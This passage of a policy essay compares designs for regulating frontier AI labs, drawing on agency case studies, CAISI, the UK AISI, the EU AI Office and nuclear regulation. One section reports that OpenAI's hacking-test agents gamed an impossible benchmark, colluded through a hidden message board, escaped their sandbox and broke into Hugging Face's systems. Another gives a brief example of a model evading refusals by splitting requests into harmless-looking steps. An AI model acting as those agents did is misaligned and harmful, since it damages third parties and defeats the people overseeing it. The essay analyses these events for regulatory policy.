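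The agency's scandals also support the usual account less than they seem to. The most notorious involved gifts, parties and sexual relationships between oil company contacts and staff in a programme that sold the government's share of the oil. Those employees worked in revenue and didn't regulate drilling. A later report did find that inspectors at a Louisiana office had accepted meals, hunting trips and tickets to sporting events. But one employee explained that nearly all the inspectors had worked for oil companies and had grown up in the same towns as the people they inspected, and reorganising the agency would not have changed those ties.

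Carrigan is less convincing about leasing and safety, which shared a division. The department had combined them because the two agencies that handled them before 1982 had coordinated badly. Carrigan acknowledges that the merger made it easier for the MMS to favour production when politicians and the public wanted more oil. But they would have wanted more oil even if a separate bureau had handled safety. An online commentary, *Why Agencies Fail*, argues that when the MMS rushed permits, it was doing what members of Congress from the Gulf expected.

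This evidence suggests that the agency's structure left safety poorly protected, and that politics then determined how much that mattered. Separating leasing from safety was therefore a reasonable reform. Separating revenue from both probably did much less for safety, because revenue staff had already worked largely apart from the other two functions for almost thirty years.

### Carrigan's comparison of 144 agencies

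Carrigan also tested whether agencies with mixed roles generally perform worse. Between 2002 and 2008, the White House budget office scored nearly every federal programme from 0 to 100 on whether it had met its goals. Carrigan combined these scores into one for each of 144 agencies and picked out the 38 that both regulated and had some other major function, such as giving grants or doing research.

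| Type of agency | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation only | 11 | 63.3 |
| No regulation | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulation and another function | 38 | 47.9 |

Agencies that combined regulation with other work scored about nine points lower than the other agencies as a group. The gap stayed almost the same after Carrigan controlled for funding and political leanings, or for each agency's department. Agencies that combined several kinds of non-regulatory work mostly did no worse than the rest, so regulation seems unusually hard to combine with other work.

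But the mixed agencies did about equally badly at both jobs, scoring 49.0 for their regulatory programmes and 48.2 for the others. If promotion had just displaced regulation, the promotional programmes should have done well. Unclear priorities explain this pattern better. In a staff survey, 29% of employees at mixed agencies strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with about 32% elsewhere. The difference is small, so it probably explains only part of the gap.

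The scores are imperfect evidence about capture. They measure whether a programme met its goals, so an agency that wanted to please an industry could choose goals such as issuing permits quickly and score highly for lax regulation. The budget office also gave more conservative agencies higher scores, by about 11 points for a difference in conservatism like that between the Labor and Interior departments. Carrigan allowed for this in his analysis, but the bias is larger than the effect he was measuring, which is a reason to treat the exact figure with caution.

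Carrigan's later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, advises reformers to focus on combinations of roles that conflict with a programme's goals. By that criterion, a body that both tests models and writes testing standards is less worrying than one that must also help the labs sell their models.

### CAISI and the Commerce Department

All three bills in Congress would put the safety regulator in the Commerce Department, which helps American companies export their products. Much like Japan's nuclear agency, the regulator would have its own safety mandate but a boss whose success depended partly on the industry's growth.

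CAISI already has some of this difficulty. In September 2025 it published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek less capable and less secure than American ones. The Commerce Secretary used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI. The tests may have been sound, but a buyer in Brazil or India would have some reason to wonder whether the Commerce Department would have publicised the opposite result as readily.

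CAISI is also a research partner of the labs it tests. Its August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic give it access to new models and provide for joint research on how to evaluate models and reduce their risks. This collaboration is useful because the labs' engineers understand their models best, but it becomes a problem if CAISI later has to decide whether a safeguard it worked on is good enough for release.

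Thomas agrees that Commerce leans towards industry but would keep the supervisor there. He argues that any federal agency now reflects the views of the party in power, so the choice should depend on expertise, which CAISI has. Among the other candidates, the SEC can't evaluate a model for biological threats, and a new agency could take years to set up.

This argument goes a little too far. A president who can control any agency still can't watch all of them every day, and most decisions about a model would be too small to reach the White House. A Commerce Secretary who had just promised a foreign government early access to American AI would be badly placed to judge whether a model should be delayed.

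Thomas would divide CAISI in two. The new supervisor would take over testing frontier models before release and coordinating between federal agencies. Standards, international work and the assessment of foreign rivals' models would stay with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a part of Commerce that writes voluntary technical standards and has no regulatory powers. He also proposes an industry-funded body, in which the staff who check whether labs follow the rules would be separate from those who design the tests.

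Dividing CAISI this way would protect NIST's relationship with industry, because companies could share technical problems with people who had no power to punish them. The body that decides whether American models are safe would also no longer compare them with foreign rivals. But the Commerce Secretary would remain in charge of both halves, so the conflict between promoting the industry and restraining it would persist at the Secretary's level.

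The Council on Foreign Relations article on a possible AI regulator proposes a different division, into safety specifications, testing infrastructure and evaluation. One organisation would define what "safe" and "tested" mean and take no money from AI companies. The companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through an engineering group such as MLCommons, which runs widely used AI benchmarks. Evaluators would use those tools. The three functions would be separate in structure and funding.

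Separating these roles would stop a lab from paying for a convenient definition of safety. It would work best if the definitions changed slowly, as they do for electrical plugs. But frontier models change between tests, and there is no settled science of testing them, as the article itself notes. Evaluators will keep finding gaps in the specifications, so they will need to talk constantly to the people who write them, and each separation slows that communication.

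### Should Britain's tester become a regulator?

AISI is the clearest example of the access problem because it tests models only with the labs' consent. Computer Weekly reported that a parliamentary committee was worried in 2024 that developers had not given the institute the early access they had promised. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that a House of Lords committee asked for better governance and openness at the institute and its parent department to guard against capture.

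*Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, argues for legal powers. It says that voluntary cooperation can't guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI thinks a model is dangerous and the lab disagrees. The committee listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of independent checks on labs' safety claims, controls on models that labs use internally, compulsory incident reports and a power to stop a release. It thought that ministers answerable to Parliament should decide which risks were acceptable.

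Parliament could give the missing powers to AISI or to a separate regulator. One reason to prefer a separate regulator is that enforcement could weaken AISI's existing work. AISI has depended on cooperation from the labs and on hiring talented people, and the committee wants to protect both. A researcher from a lab might happily spend two years at a scientific institute but be less keen to join an enforcement agency. Lab staff might also stop telling AISI about problems they only half understand if their remarks could be used in a case against their employer.

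Another reason not to make AISI the official investigator is that it would have to investigate itself. In September, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament about incidents in which AI agents had taken consequential actions that their operators never intended, and he listed AISI among the organisations that had reported one (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*).

AISI has not obviously been timid. On 29 November it wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to warn that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. Burnham read from the letter to MPs the next day, according to Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). However, a warning about the whole industry gives no single lab a reason to withhold its models. A better test of AISI's independence would be a public finding that a named lab should delay a release.

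At the same hearing, Liam Byrne MP, chair of the business committee, said Anthropic had redacted much of what an outside evaluator had published about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe. A lab may have good reasons to remove material, such as protecting security details, but under a voluntary agreement nobody can check those reasons. Burnham wants independent experts who could verify labs' risk management, possibly from inside the labs. These experts would need a legal right to publish, or at least to report everything to a regulator.

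A separate regulator would solve the problem of access only if it could order a lab to hand over a model and then let AISI test it. AISI could then keep its scientific character, because the regulator would make the demands. But enforcement staff would depend on AISI for their technical knowledge and might struggle to question its conclusions.

Public research funding can create similar conflicts. In September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the government about Matt Clifford, the chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. She objected that he planned to keep that post while taking a lobbying role at Anthropic (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, House of Commons, 2026). Much of ARIA's research involves AI, and she called this a clear conflict of interest. ARIA isn't a regulator, so the danger is favouritism in funding or a leak of commercial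 information. Stepping out of meetings can handle occasional conflicts, but it works badly when much of an agency's business affects the same company.

### The EU's AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office combines more roles than CAISI or AISI. It supports European AI companies and research, tests models, and enforces the AI Act. It also organised the drafting of the code of practice on how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the Act. Independent experts wrote the code after consulting labs and others, and the office now uses it to judge the labs that have signed it.

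Separate units within the office handle innovation, safety and compliance, but they share a director and answer to a commissioner who is also responsible for Europe's technological competitiveness. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar arrangement after 1961. The conflict may take a different form in Europe, since most frontier labs are American. A regulator that also promotes European AI might be tempted to go easy on European developers and be strict with their foreign rivals, so even a deserved fine could look like protectionism.

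The office has had its full enforcement powers only since August, so there is almost no record to judge. One benefit of combining roles is that staff who had followed the arguments over each clause of the code would know its purpose and could recognise a lab that was complying only on paper.

### Government as a customer

In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A government that depends on a lab's model for military planning or cyber defence has a reason not to suspend it, even if a regulator in another department finds a serious fault.

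A customer may also want fewer safeguards. In early 2026 the Defense Department pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the department designated it a risk to the military supply chain. The dispute shows how much pressure a government can put on a lab as a buyer. If the same officials had licensed Anthropic's models, they could also have threatened to delay its next release.

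Involving security agencies creates a related problem. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that a testing body's findings will be valuable to national security, and that the body could turn into a branch of the intelligence services. If it found that a model was unusually good at breaking into computers, it might face pressure to keep the finding secret so the government could use the capability. Leaving security agencies out isn't a good answer either, because a foreign rival might discover the danger first.

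A government's purchases from AI labs can support its regulation of them when its interests as buyer and regulator agree. Thomas suggests that the government could buy only from labs that follow approved safety standards, even before Congress passes a law. This would have little effect on a lab that earned almost all its money from private customers, but most large labs want government business.

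### When combined roles fail, and when they help

A body's roles conflict most when it needs something from a lab that it can't get elsewhere. The FAA could not certify an airliner without Boeing's engineers, and AISI can't test an unreleased model without its developer. In such cases, giving the body a legal right to what it needs may help more than moving one of its roles to another body.

Combining roles is also risky when officials have to judge their own earlier decisions. American aviation partly avoids this because an independent board investigates crashes and can criticise the FAA, though it cannot fine anyone or write rules. The board was free to question how the FAA had certified the 737 MAX. Frontier models have no equivalent board, so if a licensed model caused an accident, the regulator that approved it would probably lead the inquiry itself.

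Separation helps less when one politician controls both bodies. It also helps little when the two roles hardly affect each other, as with collecting royalties and regulating drilling safety.

Combining roles in one body helps when one role produces knowledge that another needs. Suppose a lab reports that its model refused 99% of requests for help with a dangerous virus. An enforcement lawyer may accept the figure. A tester who has spent a week with the model might know that it refuses direct questions but answers the same ones when they are split into harmless-looking steps. If the two work for the same body, the lawyer can learn this from the tester in an informal conversation.

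The FAA lost some of this knowledge by handing so much of the checking to Boeing. Its officials could still approve the aircraft, but they understood the software less well than the people they were supposed to supervise. A regulator that left all its testing to outside organisations would run the same risk.

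## Which design would suit a handful of AI labs?

Most of the evidence about splitting regulators comes from finance, and frontier labs differ from banks in ways that limit how far it applies. Some of these differences favour a single regulator, while others favour two. Several matter more for whether a government needs to build a new conduct regulator at all, a question that seldom comes up in finance.

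### How labs differ from banks

The world has perhaps a dozen frontier labs, while a large country may have thousands of banks, insurers and brokers. With so few firms, two regulators could coordinate easily because the same few officials would meet over every case, which weakens the argument for a merger. The small number of labs also makes a new conduct regulator just for AI look wasteful, since privacy and consumer agencies already have power over them.

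One argument for a single regulator is that few people outside the labs can test a frontier model properly, and two agencies would compete to hire them. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) made a similar point in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, arguing that if AI governance stayed fragmented, each international organisation would have to pay for its own machine learning experts. However, two national regulators could avoid this duplication by sharing one testing team.

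AI has no agreed measure of safety, which is a reason for having separate regulators. A bank's capital ratio compares its owners' money with its assets, adjusted for risk. The ratio can mislead, but if the minimum is 8% and a bank has 6%, everyone can see that the supervisor ought to act. AI regulators have no test score that shows when a model has become too dangerous to run. The head of a combined agency could therefore neglect safety for years without any published figure getting worse.

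The best technical argument for a single regulator is probably that the same fault in a model can cause both safety and conduct harms. A bank's reckless loans and misleading brochures often come from different departments. But one training fault might make an AI agent ignore instructions, so that it deletes a customer's files in one case and breaks into another company's servers in another, and both regulators would want to question the same engineers.

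The head of a single regulator can settle a dispute quickly, which matters when a lab releases several models a year. But merging agencies takes time, and a bad choice may be hard to undo. Cihon and colleagues warned that "locking-in an inadequate structure may pose a fate worse than fragmentation". This favours the design that needs the least new legislation.

Most governments will also regulate companies based abroad. They need one body that can negotiate with a foreign lab, demand its models and deal with its home government. A safety regulator could do that on its own, because conduct cases mostly depend on what happened to local customers.

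### Supervising labs as officials supervise banks

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills recommends adapting bank supervision to AI labs but doesn't settle how many agencies should do the supervising. Wills defines supervision as strong powers to gather information combined with discretion over how to act on it. By law, a lab would have to accept supervision before doing certain things, such as training a model above a set amount of computing power. Officials could then read internal documents, sit in on meetings and interview staff at any level.

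At first, supervisors might do little more than spread good safety practices from one lab to another. If they later found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. They could also learn how a lab uses its unreleased models. Supervision suits a technology whose dangers nobody can list in advance, because supervisors can ask about a new problem without waiting for a new rule.

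Supervisors with discretion may make arbitrary decisions or grow too deferential to the labs, and the secrets they hold would attract hackers. Wills's full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, therefore argues for supervision only where no other kind of regulation would work, where the aim is important enough to justify these risks, and where supervisors could achieve it.

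Wills also wants supervisors to focus on the most serious risks and avoid "mission creep" into areas that other regulators handle better, which favours a body limited to safety. An official who could both delay a lab's next release and decide its privacy case would have a great deal of informal power over the lab, which might give way on privacy to get its model approved.

Governments have hired few of the people that AI supervision needs. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) puts CAISI's funding at $11.0 million and proposes raising it to $28.0 million in the 2027 financial year. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million and considers that too small. Representative Jay Obernolte thinks CAISI probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director,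 told him in January that CAISI could benefit from more resources, FedScoop (2026) reported.

Federal pay scales stop at around $250,000, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. If CAISI spent its entire $11.0 million budget on salaries at that level, it could employ 44 people and would have nothing left for computing. Splitting that budget between two technical agencies would leave both weak.

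### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in is a real case for comparing the designs. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each AI agent had to exploit a particular software weakness and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that it ran the agents in isolated environments with some safeguards switched off. Most of the later trouble came from an experimental model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to release.

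Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. They found they could leave each other notes in a shared store of software packages. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

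OpenAI had several chances to intervene. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using an earlier message board and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were probing the internal network, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop. On 5 July staff found signs that someone had taken administrator control of the package store. They took the store offline, added protections and restarted the hacking tests two days later.

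The agents found another way onto the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems, ran code on 41 server processes and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a security incident, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't yet know its own agents were responsible. OpenAI realized this on 20 July, told Hugging Face and stopped the tests. It told the public on 21 July and shut down the experimental model on 25 July. OpenAI says that stopping the tests and shutting down the model were its own decisions.

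OpenAI also decided what outsiders could investigate. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at its offices and received about 1,300 agent transcripts. OpenAI chose the dates they could cover and could remove anything that wasn't already public, though METR found no important redactions beyond those it described. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits on this one incident, equal to nearly 4% of CAISI's annual budget.

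METR depends on good relationships with the labs, and it admitted that fear of discouraging future invitations had affected its judgement while drafting and editing its report, though it stood by its conclusions. One reader commenting on an online version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, called for laws compelling labs to submit to investigation after serious incidents. METR wants labs to log such incidents and preferably let independent researchers investigate the worst, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

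### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating OpenAI after the Hugging Face hack, which he now calls "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). He sued on 16 November, 118 days after OpenAI's announcement. He blames the hack on a lack of safeguards (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026) and also criticises OpenAI's monitoring in the complaint (AFP, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

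California's lawsuit against OpenAI covers both safety and conduct. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that Bonta considers OpenAI a "public nuisance" because its practices endanger the public, and that he accuses it of making deceptive promises about safety. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from those practices. OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem that every major lab has identified. The court has not decided whether the allegations are true.

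### The same break-in under five designs

The rest of this comparison is inference and assumes the same law under every design. That law requires a lab to report any loss of control over an agent within 72 hours, even if the agent never leaves the company, and allows the safety authority to order the lab to stop a test. Under this law, OpenAI's report on the events of 5 July would have been due on 8 July, three days before the agents got into Hugging Face's live systems. An examiner with the powers Wills describes might have acted earlier by asking on 27 June why the run was continuing.

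Under **one regulator with two divisions**, a duty officer could send the report to both divisions on 8 July, and the agency's head could halt the tests without consulting anyone. After the break-in, the agency could investigate both the loss of control and OpenAI's promises, then impose one penalty. It might not be able to compensate Hugging Face, which was neither a user nor a customer of OpenAI in this case, so Hugging Face would probably have to sue. The greatest danger would be that, during settlement talks, OpenAI might offer better security if the agency dropped the deception claim, and outsiders might never learn that the conduct division had objected. If the agency had received the report and done nothing, it would also be investigating its own mistake.

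**Two new regulators.** The safety regulator would receive the report and could order the halt. The AI conduct regulator would learn of the incident through a referral or, at worst, from OpenAI's announcement on 21 July. It could penalise false promises about safety even if the safety regulator had already settled. One agent copied rows from a private dataset into a public one, and if those rows contained personal data, the country's privacy authority would want to investigate. Unless the government took AI cases away from its existing privacy and consumer agencies, OpenAI would face four regulators instead of two, and there might still be none responsible for Hugging Face's losses.

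**A new safety regulator could work beside the existing conduct bodies.** Australia plans a similar arrangement, and the bills in Congress would probably lead to this design. In July, American conduct enforcers could already sue OpenAI, but no safety regulator could demand a report about an internal test and order the test stopped. Creating one would fill that gap without adding a conduct agency. Hugging Face would probably still need its own lawsuit to recover its losses, as in the two previous designs.

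The existing bodies would need technical help. A Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office press release about a coalition of state attorneys general, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, says OpenAI "released" the experimental model, but OpenAI had kept it for internal research. The mistake does little harm in a press release but could damage a case in court.

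There would also be many enforcers. Florida has sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's dangers to the public, including children, according to the state Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. A judge in California might order OpenAI to change its tests in one way while the safety regulator required a different change. Courts should therefore hear from the safety regulator before ordering technical changes.

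**A supervised self-regulatory organisation** funded by the industry could pay for engineers who would immediately see why the message board mattered. Under Mark Thomas's design, it could examine OpenAI and impose lighter penalties, while the government supervisor would handle the major ones. If both bodies had to approve a halt, they would have only three days to agree. The plans from Google and Demis Hassabis centre on reviewing models before release, so this one could have escaped review. If the report described an unrepaired weakness in widely used software, the organisation would have to keep that from the rival labs represented on its board. Existing agencies would still handle deception and privacy.

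**Several regulators could share oversight, with one in the lead.** If the safety regulator led, it would receive the report, halt the tests under its own powers and tell the other agencies. After the break-in, it could make one request for OpenAI's logs on behalf of all the agencies, while each kept its own power to impose penalties. Fewer issues would go unnoticed, though a small privacy team might defer to the lead regulator on a question the team ought to pursue. In the United States, a federal lead regulator couldn't direct California's attorney general unless Congress overrode state law.

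### Britain's nuclear regulators

Britain is trying the lead-regulator approach in its nuclear industry. The economist John Fingleton reviewed the industry's regulation for the government and found that a single defence project could face as many as six regulators with none in charge (*Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*).

His clearest example is Winfrith, a closed reactor site where contractors had to remove asbestos. After four years of progress, a change of regulator led to the withdrawal of the approved plan. The site's operator had to get an asbestos licence even though its contractor already held one, and the work didn't change. The operator lost 12 months and about £8.5 million. Something similar could happen to an AI lab if a safety regulator approved its system for monitoring misuse and a privacy regulator later made the lab start again.

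The review is useful evidence, but it isn't a neutral comparison of regulatory structures. The government had asked for faster and cheaper projects, and the review doesn't cite the evidence behind its case studies. Fingleton also blames excessive caution, slow ministers and companies with little incentive to cut costs, so reducing the number of regulators would fix only some of the problems.

Fingleton recommended having a lead regulator immediately and then a five-member commission that could settle disputes between regulators. He also wanted only one regulator for each type of hazard where possible. That principle is compatible with separating safety from conduct, since an unfair subscription contract and a model that can attack a power grid are different hazards. But it counts against having two bodies that both test models for dangerous capabilities.

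Voluntary coordination has worked at Sellafield, a large nuclear site where leaders of six organisations have met every quarter since 2014 to remove obstacles to urgent clean-up work. Similar groups did less well at other sites, perhaps because those sites had no comparable emergency. AI regulators might likewise cooperate well only during an emergency such as a break-in.

In the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), ministers agreed that no single body could arbitrate between the regulators, and promised to legislate for the commission. The lead-regulator model began in March, with the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) as the default lead. The commission should be fully working by summer 2028, according to the ONR's *Positive progress made on nuclear Taskforce recommendations to reduce regulatory complexity* (2026). It is too early to know whether the model or the commission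 will save time or money.

Until then the lead is mainly a point of contact for developers and cannot overrule the other regulators. The government also plans to let it consider economic growth when it makes safety decisions. Giving an AI safety regulator a similar duty would bring back the conflict between promoting an industry and licensing it.

### The best case for a single regulator

California's two main claims depend on much of the same evidence. Investigators need to know how OpenAI's safeguards worked and what staff knew on 27 June to decide both whether the company endangered the public and whether its promises about safety were deceptive. A single regulator could send one team, which would matter a great deal in a country with only 20 people able to read the transcripts.

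In an emergency, a single regulator could quickly settle a conflict over whether to keep or delete users' conversations. It would also have little excuse for treating an incident as another agency's job. Protecting its safety posts and publishing its internal disagreements would limit its main weaknesses.

The published proposals for a single AI regulator mostly stop short of merging safety and conduct oversight. In *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman propose that Britain create one flexible regulator for the most advanced AI development. They note that the government admitted in its 2021 strategy that relying on existing regulators could produce contradictory rules and overlapping mandates. But they would deal with copyright and discrimination by updating other laws, so their regulator looks more like a safety specialist than a merged agency. Cass Sunstein's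 proposed commission would have broad powers over labs, though his case for it is mainly about dangerous AI. *Seeing the full picture* (2025) proposes an "integrated" model that combines new AI rules with existing law, but it does not propose a single agency.

### The best case for a split

A separate conduct enforcer can act when the safety body is weak or silent. In June, Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter to the White House about reports that CAISI had received orders to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Whether or not those reports were right, no federal official could have given the same order to California's attorney general, who later sued OpenAI. Cihon and colleagues note that a fragmented system fails completely only if all its parts fail at once, and in this case CAISI and the attorney general answer to different politicians.

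A conduct enforcer also depends less on the labs' goodwill. METR had to think about whether OpenAI would invite it back, but an attorney general can demand documents in court.

Existing conduct bodies can start work now. Moving their AI cases into a new agency would mean rewriting several laws and splitting up experienced teams, even though many of the cases would involve ordinary matters such as billing and advertising. The government could instead put that effort into creating a safety regulator, which it lacks.

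For most governments, the best choice is therefore a new safety regulator beside the existing conduct bodies. The safety regulator would lead whenever a lab loses control of a model. It would also house the main testing team and lend its experts to the other bodies. A small country with very few specialists might reasonably prefer a single agency, especially if it already has a good single regulator for finance. The comparisons below are judgements, and they assume that each design has adequate legal powers.

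| Design | Mandate conflict | Information | Arbitrage | Capture | Staffing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One regulator with two divisions | Quick decisions, but safety staff may drift to complaints | Easiest to share, if the divisions talk | Hardest for a lab to exploit by relabelling an incident | One captured leader can weaken both objectives | One pool of experts |
| Two new regulators | Each objective has its own staff, but disputes need a referee | Depends on prompt referral | A lab may present a safety failure as a consumer matter | Harder to capture both, unless one politician controls them | Most expensive, with two agencies competing for experts |
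| New safety regulator beside existing conduct bodies | Safety has its own staff, but several conduct bodies may disagree | Depends on referral to several bodies | Relabelling is possible, but any body can reopen the facts | Conduct bodies depend little on labs | One new expert team, which must help the others |
| Supervised self-regulatory organisation | Safety stays separate from conduct | Labs may share more, but the public may learn less | Labs may push for a narrow perimeter | Most exposed to labs, less exposed to a president | Best able to match labs' pay |
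| Several regulators with one in the lead | The lead can broker a compromise but may lack power to impose it | One entry point, with the lead passing on reports | Harder to play regulators against one another | Others can act if the lead won't, unless they defer to it | Shared experts, but coordination takes time |
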